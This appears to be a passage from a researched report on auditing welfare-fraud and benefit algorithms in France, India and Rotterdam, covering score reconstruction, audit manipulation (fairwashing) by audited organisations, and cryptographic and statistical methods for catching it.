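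La Quadrature dates the end of the second version to 2018, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to 2020. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains most of the difference. The fund built the next version in 2018 but deployed it only in late 2019. When the two groups published their results, the newest formula they could run had therefore been out of use for about four years.

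La Quadrature invented five households, each with two children. One was well off, one had two parents on the minimum wage, one had a single parent on the minimum wage, one lived on minimum income benefit, and one included a disabled parent who worked. The group had to fill in about thirty variables for each household, but varied only those related to work, income, benefits, marital status and disability. The well-off family scored close to zero, while the families on minimum income benefit or disability benefit scored much higher. La Quadrature admits that it made many assumptions and offers the scores only as an indication.

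Lighthouse Reports and Le Monde tried to avoid choosing every detail. They fixed the few variables that defined a type of household, varied all the others, and found the lowest and highest possible raw scores, a and b. The model turns a raw score z into a risk score with the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so they took the average of that function over the whole range:

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \frac{dz}{1+e^{-z}} = \frac{\ln(1+e^{b}) - \ln(1+e^{a})}{b-a}$$

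A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, and a person who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66. The calculation treats every raw score between the extremes as equally common, so these are not the average scores of real households. If the raw score for some type of household can run from −4 to 2, the formula gives an average of 0.35. But a typical household of that type scores 0.12 if most have raw scores near −2, and 0.73 if most are near 1. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges the underlying problem that the journalists didn't know which characteristics occur together.

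The auditors also set the cut-off for "high risk" at 0.6, because 89% of the people the model flagged had scored at least that much. The model therefore flagged few people who scored below 0.6, but it may also have flagged only a minority of those above it, so a household scoring 0.66 may have been at little risk of a check.

The ranking of the households is more reliable than their scores because, in the actual code, a high income lowered the score and disability benefit raised it, whatever else the auditors assumed. An older CNAF analysis of real checks offers some support. In 2015, single-parent families' share of investigations was more than twice their share of claimants. However, that figure covers all investigations, including those unrelated to the score.

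Real scores would have allowed a much better check, but according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, claimants can learn their own score only by making a data access request under European privacy law. A score is far more informative than a flag, because it can be converted back into a raw score and compared with the auditor's calculation. Suppose the known variables give a claimant a raw score of 0.20, which corresponds to a risk score of 0.55, but the fund reports a risk score of 0.66. That corresponds to a raw score that is also 0.66, so if the claimant's other details are right, the hidden variables must have added 0.46. Scores from a handful of claimants with different circumstances could reveal a good deal about what those variables are. The comparison works only if the scores come from the same version of the model as the auditor's code.

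### What changed in France in 2025 and 2026

On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model, which local offices had started using that month. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) points out that the fund had previously refused to release the code of any version still in use. The release consists of four programs. One scores the months before France began pre-filling claimants' income declarations, another prepares data on claimants' corrections to those declarations, a third scores the later months, and the last combines the two scores.

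Anyone can now score invented households on the current formula. CNAF lists an odds ratio for each characteristic, which is the number by which that characteristic multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. The table compares two otherwise identical couples, using the part of the model for the earlier months.

| | One low wage | Two high wages |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Partner not working: 1.3 | Both working: 0.8 |
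| Average benefits per month | €200 to €1,400: 1.5 | Under €200: 1 |
| In-work benefit per month | Over €250: 2.7 | None: 1 |
| Income | 0.9 times the minimum wage: 1.1 | 5 times the minimum wage: 0.5 |
| All four multiplied | 5.8 | 0.4 |

The low-wage couple's odds are about 14 times those of the high-earning couple. If the model gave the high earners a 3% risk, it would give the low-wage couple about 31%. Even when a formula is published, small ambiguities can change the result. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief, notes that the fund's explanation doesn't specify whether income is per person or per household. If it is per person, the low-wage couple falls into a lower band with an odds ratio of 0.8, and the ratio between the couples drops from about 14 to between 10 and 11.

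Findings about an old version of a model can also go out of date quickly. In the version La Quadrature tested, receiving disability benefit while working was one of the characteristics that raised the score most. The new model has no variable for disability benefits. CNAF included them among the candidate variables, but they didn't pass the statistical selection. CNAF also excluded claimants' address, sex and nationality, and nearly all data on their behaviour, such as how often they log in to their account. An auditor who assumed in February 2026 that the old formula still applied would have wrongly accused the fund of using disability benefit to raise scores.

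La Quadrature's broader prediction, made in 2023, has held up better: that any model designed to find overpayments would target poorer households, because their benefits have the most complicated rules. CNAF now accepts that its model inherently selects low-income households more than better-off ones, though it selects those with no income less often, since they have less to get wrong. In its random checks, 42% of households receiving more than €250 a month in in-work benefit had a large, long-running overpayment, compared with 11% of those receiving none. The higher scores therefore partly reflect real differences in overpayments. Testing whether the model also wrongly selects some groups more than others requires false positive rates, which nobody can calculate from the formula.

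Invented households also cannot show how the model affects groups that it has no variable for, such as foreign nationals. The best evidence on this comes from an internal CNAF study of October 2025. La Quadrature and its allies obtained the study and submitted it to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, where they are challenging the use of the score. According to La Quadrature, the study found that single parents, particularly women, and households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented in the top 5% of scores. The group quotes CNAF as disputing that its own study is reliable or meaningful.

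Local offices check far fewer than 5% of households. In 2021, they made about 254,000 checks based on the score, covering 1.9% of households. La Quadrature considers it extremely unlikely that the disparities would disappear among the people actually checked. This inference is probably right, since offices check almost all of the highest scores. In principle, though, a group that makes up 40% of the top 5% could make up all of the top 1.9% or none of it. Inspectors also use other information and plan their home visits partly to save travel.

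CNAF seems to have had figures that could settle this for the old model. *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), the minutes of its ethics committee, records that the fund compared the top scores with the checks it had launched in 2024. The fund postponed the same comparison for the new model until it had enough data from real use. The old model is still relevant because it was in force when the plaintiffs first asked the fund to abandon the score. They requested its code on 28 January 2026 and had received no answer when they filed their brief two days later.

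### Testing the vendor's general product

La Quadrature and Le Monde got code partly because CNAF had built the model itself. Public bodies that buy their software usually refuse to release the code on the ground that it belongs to the vendor. Amnesty International ran into this problem with Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to help decide who qualifies for welfare. The authority that received the information requests replied that the vendor, Posidex Technologies, had rights over the code and data. It did not consider whether the public interest justified disclosure.

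Samagra Vedika combines records from many government databases, including those for pensions, ration cards, vehicles and electricity connections. These databases spell names and addresses differently, so the software has to work out which records belong to the same person, a task known as entity resolution. It first groups records that look roughly alike, to avoid comparing every record with every other. It then scores the similarity of each pair within a group, treats pairs above a threshold as matches, and combines the matches into one profile per person. A wrong match that adds a stranger's car to a widow's profile may make her look too rich to qualify for a pension.

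Amnesty International couldn't test this system, so it planned to test EntityMatch, the general product Posidex had used as the system's basis. EntityMatch was on sale, and customers could submit records through an interface. The researchers would invent records with the same structure as the state's data, submit many versions with different numbers of true matches, and compare the results with the correct answers. They wanted to know whether the software excluded eligible families arbitrarily, how accurately it found real duplicates, and whether its errors affected certain groups more than others.

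The auditor decides whether two invented records belong to the same person, and so knows the right answer, which isn't the case for an invented claimant sent to a fraud model. The auditor can therefore measure false matches as well as differences in match rates. Realistic spelling variations would be harder to invent because people in Telangana speak so many languages and dialects.

The researchers spent a year on the audit but never ran the test because the software cost too much. They might also have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to buy it, which could have prevented them from publishing the results.

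Even a completed test would have left out settings that the state or the vendor had chosen for Samagra Vedika, most obviously the threshold. As in police face search, the threshold trades false matches against missed duplicates. An auditor could test a range of thresholds. If the software made more false matches for one community's names at every plausible threshold, the exact setting would matter less.

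The risk of a false match also depends on how many other records each person's record is compared with after the grouping step. Suppose the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. A person's chance of a false match is then about 1 in 10,000 if their record is compared with 100 others, and about 1 in 100 if it is compared with 10,000. People with very common names probably face more comparisons. A test on a few thousand invented records can estimate how often the software confuses certain kinds of pairs, but not how many such pairs arise among the state's 380 million records.

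Amnesty International still recommends that researchers explore buying access to vendors' products. It found information requests useful for learning how the state structured its data, even though agencies nearly always refuse to release the data. But it rejects paid access as a substitute for transparency, since campaigners and journalists have to pay for evidence that the government could demand from its supplier. It wants independent auditors to get free versions of these systems, with access to the code. That seems reasonable, because a state buying the software can write a right to test it into the contract.

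### Piecing a system together from documents and testimony

The failed audit still produced a partial description of Samagra Vedika. In a presentation to the World Bank, the state government listed the details the system appears to use for matching: name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. Other researchers learned the structure of the data through information requests. The vendor's website helped explain how such software generally works.

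An auditor can infer some likely weaknesses from these sources. For example, name and address don't reliably distinguish relatives who share a home, so the software may confuse them unless it gives enough weight to the date of birth. But the auditor can't tell how often this happens, or whether the developers added a rule to prevent it. A tender has similar limits, since it describes what an agency wanted to buy, and the supplier may have delivered something else.

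Amnesty International also infers motives from the state's presentation, which put financial savings first and mentioned avoiding false accusations only much later. It argues that such priorities create an incentive to catch more duplicates even if that means more false matches. This is plausible, but officials pitching a project to a bank would probably start with the savings whatever threshold they had chosen.

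Documents about a model are also easy to misread. Lighthouse Reports had a training manual for the French model and described the model's target as monthly overpayments of at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF defines it as €600 in total, or about €100 a month. The difference changes which predictions count as correct, and an auditor with a few real cases and their labels would probably have noticed it.

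Testimony can establish that the deployed system harmed a particular person, which none of the replicas can. Al Jazeera's reporters collected accounts from dozens of people in Telangana who had lost benefits, and compared them with official documents. Some had lost their benefits because the system reportedly listed them as owning cars or other assets that they didn't own. A case like this is convincing if the family can produce the official reason for the refusal and show that it is false. The family is harmed whatever the source of the error, but the case doesn't necessarily prove that the matching software made the mistake, because the vehicle register may have listed the wrong owner.

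Auditors can't tell from dozens of cases how common such mistakes are, because reporters look for people who have been harmed. Amnesty International, citing Al Jazeera's investigations, says that systems of this kind could exclude anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of people, which is too wide a range to count as an estimate. To estimate how many people were wrongly excluded, auditors would need to draw a random sample from the state's list of rejected applicants and check whether each person was eligible, which they could do without access to the software.

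## When the audited organisation can alter the answers

In an opaque-box audit, the organisation under test answers the queries or picks the records. If a benefits office gives the auditor different answers from the ones claimants get, the auditor may analyse the answers correctly but still describe the wrong system. This is audit manipulation, which researchers also call fairwashing when the aim is to look fair.

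Volkswagen sold cars that detected an emissions test and ran cleaner until it ended. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams it found. The regulators' search results were accurate, but they no longer showed how common scams were in the rest of the library.

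An auditor who finds a mismatch can't assume that anyone meant to deceive, because some mismatches have innocent causes. Researchers have found errors in data that Facebook gave them, and Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020.

### How few answers have to change

Let d be the true gap between two groups' flag rates, ε the gap the rule allows, and n_min the size of the smaller group in the audit. Changing one answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, so an organisation that wants to pass must change at least

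$$(|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min}$$

answers. If the benefits office has a 6-point gap, the rule allows 2 points and the auditor tests 1,000 people from each group, 40 changed answers out of 2,000 are enough. In an audit of 400 people split evenly, the office could hide one percentage point by changing two answers.

The auditor can't detect the changes from the answers alone, because a fair model could have given the same ones. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that more queries to the same source don't help. Goyal and colleagues found that a detector given only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance.

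An office can mislead an auditor without falsifying any records, by choosing which ones to hand over. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) study a check in which a supervisory authority holds the full dataset and tests whether the office's sample differs from it more than a random sample would.

This check is weak when the sample is small. In a random sample of 100 people from group B, where the true flag rate is 16%, about 9 to 23 flags would be unremarkable. A hand-picked sample with 10 flags would therefore pass, and group B would appear to have the same rate as group A. With 1,000 people, the unremarkable range is about 137 to 183 flags. Having the auditor draw the sample from a numbered list of all cases would be simpler. An authority that already has the full dataset can calculate the gap directly.

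### Explanations that nobody can check

A claimant could ask the office why the model flagged them, but the office could give a false reason. In *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), a nightclub bouncer turns someone away because of their skin colour and blames their white shoes. The person knows they wore white shoes and were turned away, but can't see whether the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

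Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a single explanation from a remote system can't be verified. Suppose the office's model flags a claimant for being born abroad, which the law forbids it to consider. Another rule could flag the same claimant using only permitted inputs, for example by flagging people with exactly this claimant's permitted entries and nobody else. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules on the permitted inputs would flag this claimant. The office can explain its decision with one of these rules instead of its actual model, and the explanation will fit everything the claimant knows.

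An auditor can use paired queries to catch the lie, looking for two people who have identical permitted inputs but receive different decisions. Such a pair always exists if the model uses a forbidden input, but it may be hard to find. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of German bank customers and swapped sensitive attributes between real profiles. Swapping all four attributes (employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner) changed the decision in 4.25% of pairs, while swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%.

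They calculate that a user would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident of finding a contradiction, but those numbers correspond to 99.9% confidence. About 110 to 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. Either way, a single claimant could hardly do it alone, and the provider could block anyone who sent that many queries.

The method also depends on the decisions being real. An office that alters its answers can make both halves of a pair agree.

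### Comparing audit answers with real decisions

The auditor therefore needs a second source that the office doesn't control, and claimants are the obvious one. The auditor collects decisions that claimants received, submits their details as ordinary audit queries, and looks for mismatches.

Suppose the office changed 40 of its 1,000 answers for group B, shrinking the gap from 6 points to 2, and spread the changes at random. Each independently collected decision from that group has a 4% chance of exposing a change. The chance that 75 of them expose at least one is

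$$1 - (1 - 0.04)^{75} \approx 95\%$$

Most of those 75 people can't reveal a change, however. The office lowers group B's rate by removing flags, so all 40 changes are among the 160 people it originally flagged. If the auditor collects decisions only from those 160, each person has a 25% chance of exposing a change, and about 11 people are enough. Most claimants who contact an auditor have been investigated, so they are a very good sample for this test. If the office had added flags in group A instead, the auditor would need people from that group whom the office had not originally flagged.

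The office may also guess which claimants are in touch with the auditor, perhaps because they have complained, and answer truthfully about them. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues allow for this with a factor q, the probability that the office fails to recognise a collected case. With m changes among n answers and k collected decisions,

$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

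If the office recognises half the cases, the auditor has a 78% chance of detection with 75 decisions from group B, and needs about 150 for a 95% chance.

Mismatches with innocent causes weaken the test more. A claimant's details may have changed since the decision, or an investigator may have opened a file without any flag from the model. Suppose 2% of comparisons fail this way. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 5%, the auditor would have to find at least five mismatches among the 75 before accusing the office, and would then catch it only about 45% of the time. Raising the detection rate back to 95% would take about 270 comparisons.

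The auditor must not let the office supply that 2% figure. In this example, the altered answers produce mismatches in 5.8% of comparisons, so if the office claimed that honest answers produce mismatches in 6% and the auditor believed it, the manipulation would look normal. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this tactic works in general, and conclude that the error rate must come from outside sources such as a census. For similar reasons, a dated letter that stopped someone's payments is better evidence than a reply to a data request, which the office may write after learning of the audit.

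One test of the comparison used a simulated platform that predicted high incomes. Its real model gave women a positive prediction at 24% of men's rate, but the platform altered its answers to appear to meet an 80% rule. The auditor had to guess gender from first names and was right 94.2% of the time. Using 127 of 750 queries as cross-checks, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The paper's formula gives nearly 100% for the same inputs, so it may overestimate detection when used to plan an audit.

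Several groups could pool the decisions they collect, but then they have to trust each other. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that one dishonest participant can be enough to make a language model look fair. Each false report looks plausible by itself, but the participant has to keep adjusting the reports to cancel out the honest results, so they become inconsistent over time.

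### Checking answers against the truth

An auditor who can't collect real decisions may still know the right answers to some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the auditor sends the platform cases with known outcomes and counts the errors. If the platform has changed many answers to look fair, it will probably make more errors than a competent model should.

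The auditor has to keep these cases secret. A platform that knows how the auditor will judge its accuracy can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate enough.

Even when the audit cases were kept secret, platforms in the experiments could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases prevented this only for an easy task, deciding whether someone in a photograph was smiling. On harder tasks, unmanipulated models also make many mistakes, so the auditor has to tolerate a high error rate, and some manipulation can go undetected.

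Altered answers are especially hard to spot in fraud detection. The benefits model makes 150 errors in group B: 130 wrong flags and 20 missed frauds. Because most of its flags are wrong, removing 40 at random corrects about 32 or 33 mistakes and creates 7 or 8, which reduces the total to about 125. The altered answers look more accurate than the real ones, so an auditor who checks overall accuracy will find nothing suspicious.

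### Testing without warning

Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives the organisation time to prepare. On an online platform, an auditor can avoid this by posing as an ordinary user. Researchers who compared TikTok's official data service with its public interface during the 2024 European elections found discrepancies that they couldn't have seen in the official data alone. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues want the law to guarantee auditors access to public interfaces as well as to special audit channels.

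However, Le Merrer and colleagues warn that an auditor who tests a website this way probably breaks its terms of service. Testing a benefits office this way would be worse, because the auditor would have to submit false claims.

A law could get much of the same effect by requiring the office to log every decision as it happens and letting an inspector choose later which days to examine. The office wouldn't know in advance which days the inspector would choose. It could still tamper with the log afterwards, unless it had to deposit a copy elsewhere each day.

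### Hiding which records the auditor checks

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the organisation answers without knowing which answers the auditor will read. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one.

In the benefits example, the office and the auditor might first agree on a list of 20,000 claimants, half from each group. The office runs its model on all of them and puts the answers in a table. It then sends the auditor a digest, a short code calculated from the table. The digest commits the office to its answers without revealing them.

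The auditor secretly picks 1,000 people from each group at random. To read an answer, the auditor sends a row of encrypted numbers, with a 1 for the table column it wants and a 0 for every other column. The office can't tell which is which. It multiplies the table by the encrypted row and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. A proof also lets the auditor check that the office used the table it had committed to.

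Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues say the auditor learns nothing beyond the answers requested. That claim seems too strong. Multiplying a table by such a row returns a whole column, so the auditor could probably read some neighbouring answers too.

Retrieving an answer is quick. Not counting the set-up, it took about 1 millisecond from a 128 KiB table, 117 milliseconds from a 1 GiB table and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB table. A yes-or-no answer needs only one bit, so the smallest table could hold flags for about a million claimants. Reading 2,000 of them would take about two seconds.

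An office that doesn't know the auditor's sample has to alter answers across the whole list. Godinot and colleagues show that it will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

$$\left(|d| - \varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right) N_{\min}$$

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group on the full list. They treat this as the number the office needs, but the theorem proves only that it is enough. For a 95% chance of passing in the benefits example, the formula would have the office shift the gap by 13.4 points, more than twice the gap it wants to hide.

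To calculate the benefit directly, suppose the office alters answers only in group B, and the auditor also has 25 real decisions from that group, which the office can't recognise.

| | Sample known, gap cut to 2 points | Sample hidden, gap cut to 2 | Sample hidden, gap cut to 1 | Sample hidden, gap cut to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B answers altered | 4% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of passing the fairness test | 100% | 50% | 77% | 88% |
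| Chance that no real decision exposes a change | 36% | 36% | 28% | 21% |
| Chance of getting away with it | 36% | 18% | 21% | 19% |

If the office alters just enough answers to make the gap acceptable across the whole list, the auditor's random sample will still show too large a gap about half the time. If it alters more to be safe, it is more likely to contradict a real decision. Hiding the sample cuts the office's chance of success from 36% to about 20%. Collecting 75 real decisions instead of 25 would help more, cutting the chance to about 5% even if the office knew the sample.

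Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues report similar gains on three datasets when a provider wants to hide half of its gap from an auditor who has 50 externally verified cases. The auditor's chance of detecting this rose from 68% to 90% for race in the COMPAS data and from 20% to 36% for gender in credit card default data. For language in a hate-speech dataset, where the smallest group made up only 8% of the list, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

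These probabilities were calculated from the formulas, not measured by trying to catch simulated cheats. The counts of altered answers in the hidden audits are all for a provider that erases its entire gap, whereas in the ordinary audits it erases only half. A provider willing to risk failing the audit could alter fewer answers and be harder to detect.

The main weakness is that the cryptography does not connect the table to the model the office uses on claimants. The office could fill the table with answers from a fairer model, and the digest would commit the office to those false answers. Only the real decisions link the table to the deployed system, so an oblivious audit still needs them. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can link the two more directly, but they require more from the office.

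The protocol also assumes that the list resembles the actual caseload and that someone has the power to make the office take part.

### Whether some models are harder to audit

An office can also pass an audit honestly and then switch to a model that gives the same answers on every record the auditor checked, so repeating the queries would not reveal the switch. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the gap in flag rates between groups could then grow in the worst case. To widen the gap as much as possible, the benefits office would make 940 changes, flagging the 840 unflagged people in group B and clearing the 100 flagged people in group A. An auditor who checks 400 records can rule out at most 400 of these changes, so the gap could still grow by (940 − 400)/1,000, or 54 percentage points.

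No office would deploy such an absurd model. In experiments with real types of model, the gap grew less than it could in the worst case. Larger audits reduced the growth but didn't eliminate it.

How much an auditor can learn when the organisation can alter the answers depends largely on how flexible the model is. In a simple formula, each answer limits what the others can be, whereas a very flexible model can give almost any combination of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model can fit any answers at all, no method of choosing queries works better than random sampling. An auditor who checks 10% of each group then knows only that the gap between the groups lies in a range 180 percentage points wide, out of a possible 200.

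They also tested four types of model with 500 settings. On the two larger datasets, linear models and simple neural networks left little room for manipulation, while tree-based models generally left more. On a dataset of only 395 students, even simple models could fit the data closely and became hard to audit.

Verma and colleagues found that their chosen records worked better than random ones, especially for neural networks. This seems to contradict the proof, but they measured only how much the gap could grow, not the whole range of possible gaps. They also chose records using the model's confidence in each answer, which an auditor who sees only flags doesn't have.

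These results suggest that a public body with a simple points formula is easier to audit reliably than one with a large tree-based model. This holds only if the body must produce all its answers with a model of the declared type. If it can overwrite individual answers, as Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues assume, the type of model makes no difference.

Comparing audit answers with real decisions also fails to catch an office that deploys the same model it shows the auditor but chose that model for the wrong reasons. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (*Adversarial Multiplicity*, 2026) edited flexible models to reverse the decision for one chosen person while leaving others unchanged. Across four datasets, this worked for everyone they examined except one person, and the models' overall error score stayed within 1% of the original. Queries don't reveal such edits, but an auditor with the code and training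 data would find them.

Developers can also train many ordinary models and keep the one that gives the result they want. The effect is smaller, but even an inspection of the code and data may miss the manipulation, because the chosen model was produced from them. To prevent this, Chou and colleagues recommend that developers register their plan for training and selecting a model before they start, and commit to public, numbered versions. An auditor could then check that the deployed model came from the plan, and a claimant could find out which version made the decision.

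## What partial and full access to the inside of a model add

Organisations that open up a model usually do so in parts. They may release the scores without the formula, or the formula without the data behind it. Each part allows a new test, though some parts are of little use without the others.

### Scores instead of flags

Suppose the benefits office flags everyone who scores at least 0.15 and lets the auditor see the scores. The auditor then needs far fewer paired queries. If being born abroad adds 0.02 to every score, one pair is enough to show the difference in scores, but the flag changes only for people who would otherwise score between 0.13 and 0.15. If 1% of claimants fall in that range, an auditor who sees only flags needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of catching one change.

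Scores also let the auditor test calibration, provided the office supplies ground truth for the people it flagged. In the original example, 30% of flags were correct in group A and 18.75% in group B, which might suggest that the model overestimates the risk in group B. But the scores could look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with a score of 0.45 | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged with a score of 0.15 | 50 | 140 |
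| Frauds expected if the scores are accurate | 30 | 30 |
| Frauds found | 30 | 30 |

Here a score means the same thing in both groups, and precision differs only because so many people in group B have scores right at the threshold. If the office raised the threshold slightly, it would flag 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, but catch only about 9 of group B's frauds instead of 30. If group B's flagged people had the same mix of scores as group A's, the auditor would expect 48 frauds among them. Finding only 30 would then show that the model overestimates their risk. An auditor who sees only the flags can't distinguish these two cases.

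### The list of inputs and their weights

An auditor with a list of a model's inputs can see which fields to vary and which might stand in for a protected characteristic. Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model had no field for race or place of birth, but about 20 of its fields concerned language. Sometimes the list is almost enough to settle the legal question of whether a model discriminates. According to Lighthouse Reports, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

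A list of inputs that contains no protected characteristics is weak evidence that a model treats groups equally. Amsterdam built a welfare model with only 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or racial background. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first version still flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones.

If the model is a simple formula, its coefficients show how much each input contributes to a gap between groups. The formula multiplies each input x by a coefficient b and adds up the results, so the gap in average raw scores is

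$$\bar z_B - \bar z_A = \sum_j b_j\,(\bar x_{j,B} - \bar x_{j,A})$$

Suppose a recent house move adds 2 to the raw score and a foreign pension adds 1. In group B, 44% of people have moved and 10% have a foreign pension, compared with 20% and 5% in group A. The gap in average raw score is 2 × 0.24 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.53, and house moves account for about nine-tenths of it. The auditor needs only the average of each input in each group. The calculation doesn't fully explain the gap in flags, which also depends on how many people are near the threshold.

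Many models have no such coefficients. Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) explains that men and women could face different questions on different branches, so being male might raise one person's score and lower another's. The city released a ranking of the inputs by importance, but such a ranking doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score, so someone has to run the model to find out.

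### Code, training data and design documents

Auditors who can read the code can see how an office turns its records into inputs. Rotterdam's caseworkers could write general comments about a welfare recipient, and the program converted any comment to 1 and an empty field to 0. A comment that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as one praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used these comments.

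An auditor can also compare code with the law. If the law lets the benefits office consider house moves from the past 12 months and the program counts moves from the past 24, one line of code shows the mistake. An auditor who can only query the program would have to think of varying the date of a move to find it.

For the simplest tools, the code is the whole model. More than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a spreadsheet and a script called the *fraudescorekaart* to score benefit recipients. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how journalists obtained both and rebuilt the calculation. They found that the risk indicators included working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood.

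The training data show whom the developers left out and how they labelled everyone else. Design documents explain what the labels mean. For example, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a child-welfare score used in the Pennsylvania county estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The score could be mistaken for a measure of the risk of abuse or neglect, but a model can predict removal orders well and still be a poor guide to neglect if judges or caseworkers treat similar families differently.

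### How journalists obtained the Rotterdam model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, and the city took over its development in 2018.

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material. It made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to release so much (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). The city first sent the source code, a list of inputs and their importance, its own evaluations and its handbook for data scientists. It released the model file only after months of negotiation.

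Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web file with charts showing the distribution of each input's values. The journalists found the real records, without names or postcodes, in the file's code. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the journalists to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the journalists kept the records for the analysis and planned to delete them after publication.

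They now had 12,707 records with 315 inputs each, and a model that could score them. The city still withheld the labels, which recorded for each person whether investigators had found a breach of the rules.

### What the Rotterdam experiments found

The journalists ran two experiments, and in both they counted the highest-scoring tenth of the training records as high risk. In the first, they scored the real records and compared groups. In the second, they ran paired queries on all the records at once, for example by making everyone a man in one copy of the records and a woman in the other.

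| | Real records compared | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost 2 times as likely to be high risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a parent | Over-represented among high risk by a factor of 1.7 | By a factor of 1.09, for one child |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Parenthood itself explains little of the difference in scores between parents and others. Most of the difference must come from characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. For women the pattern is reversed. Other differences between the sexes partly hide the effect of sex on the score, so an auditor who compared only real records would have underestimated that effect.

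The effects of individual inputs also add up. When the journalists set all the language inputs to poor Dutch for everyone, people were 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk as when everyone had good Dutch. The journalists then changed several characteristics together. When every record described a migrant mother, more than 26% were rated high risk, over five times the share when every record described a single Dutch man.

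Some of these invented people were unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The journalists reduced the problem by using the source code to find more than 130 rules about which values go together. An auditor who could only query the model would have had to guess these rules.

WIRED's ranking of individuals is less reliable than the comparisons of groups. It put a typical 30-year-old man at number 16,815 of 30,000, where a higher number means a higher risk, and changing his gender to female moved him up 4,542 places. The journalists didn't have the real ranking, so they generated 30,000 random scores from a normal distribution with the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them. The order of the changes also matters in a model like this, so the same change could move a person more or fewer places if it came later.

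### What queries would have missed in Rotterdam

All of the results above come from running the model. An auditor with unlimited queries, the list of inputs and a supply of realistic records could have found them without seeing the decision trees. Access to the inside of the model helped mainly by letting the journalists run as many queries as they liked without the city's help.

Access to the training data also revealed that it underrepresented young people. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had 52. If half of those 52 had broken the rules, the true rate among young people could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised the score. Queries would have revealed the effect of age, but not how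 few young people the model had learned it from.

About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% of those the city investigated at random. This inflates the scores. If the training data differed from the caseload only in how common violations were, the correct odds would be

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} \times \frac{0.21/0.79}{0.50/0.50}$$

so a score of 0.7 would mean a risk of about 38%. The error doesn't change the ranking, which is what Rotterdam used, but it would mislead an official who read the score as a probability.

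A more serious problem with the ranking is that the city had chosen some people at random, some after anonymous tips and others in themed checks, such as checks on all men in one area. If tips find more violations than random checks do and more often concern women, the model will learn that women are a higher risk even if they aren't. The journalists couldn't test for this because they didn't know how the city had selected each person. The labels also combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes.

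The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often. Rotterdam said it had never used the script, though it had run similar tests and found disparities.

The journalists had the model file, code and training records, but without the labels they could calculate only the share of each group that the model flagged. That share was an estimate, because the training records didn't resemble the caseload.

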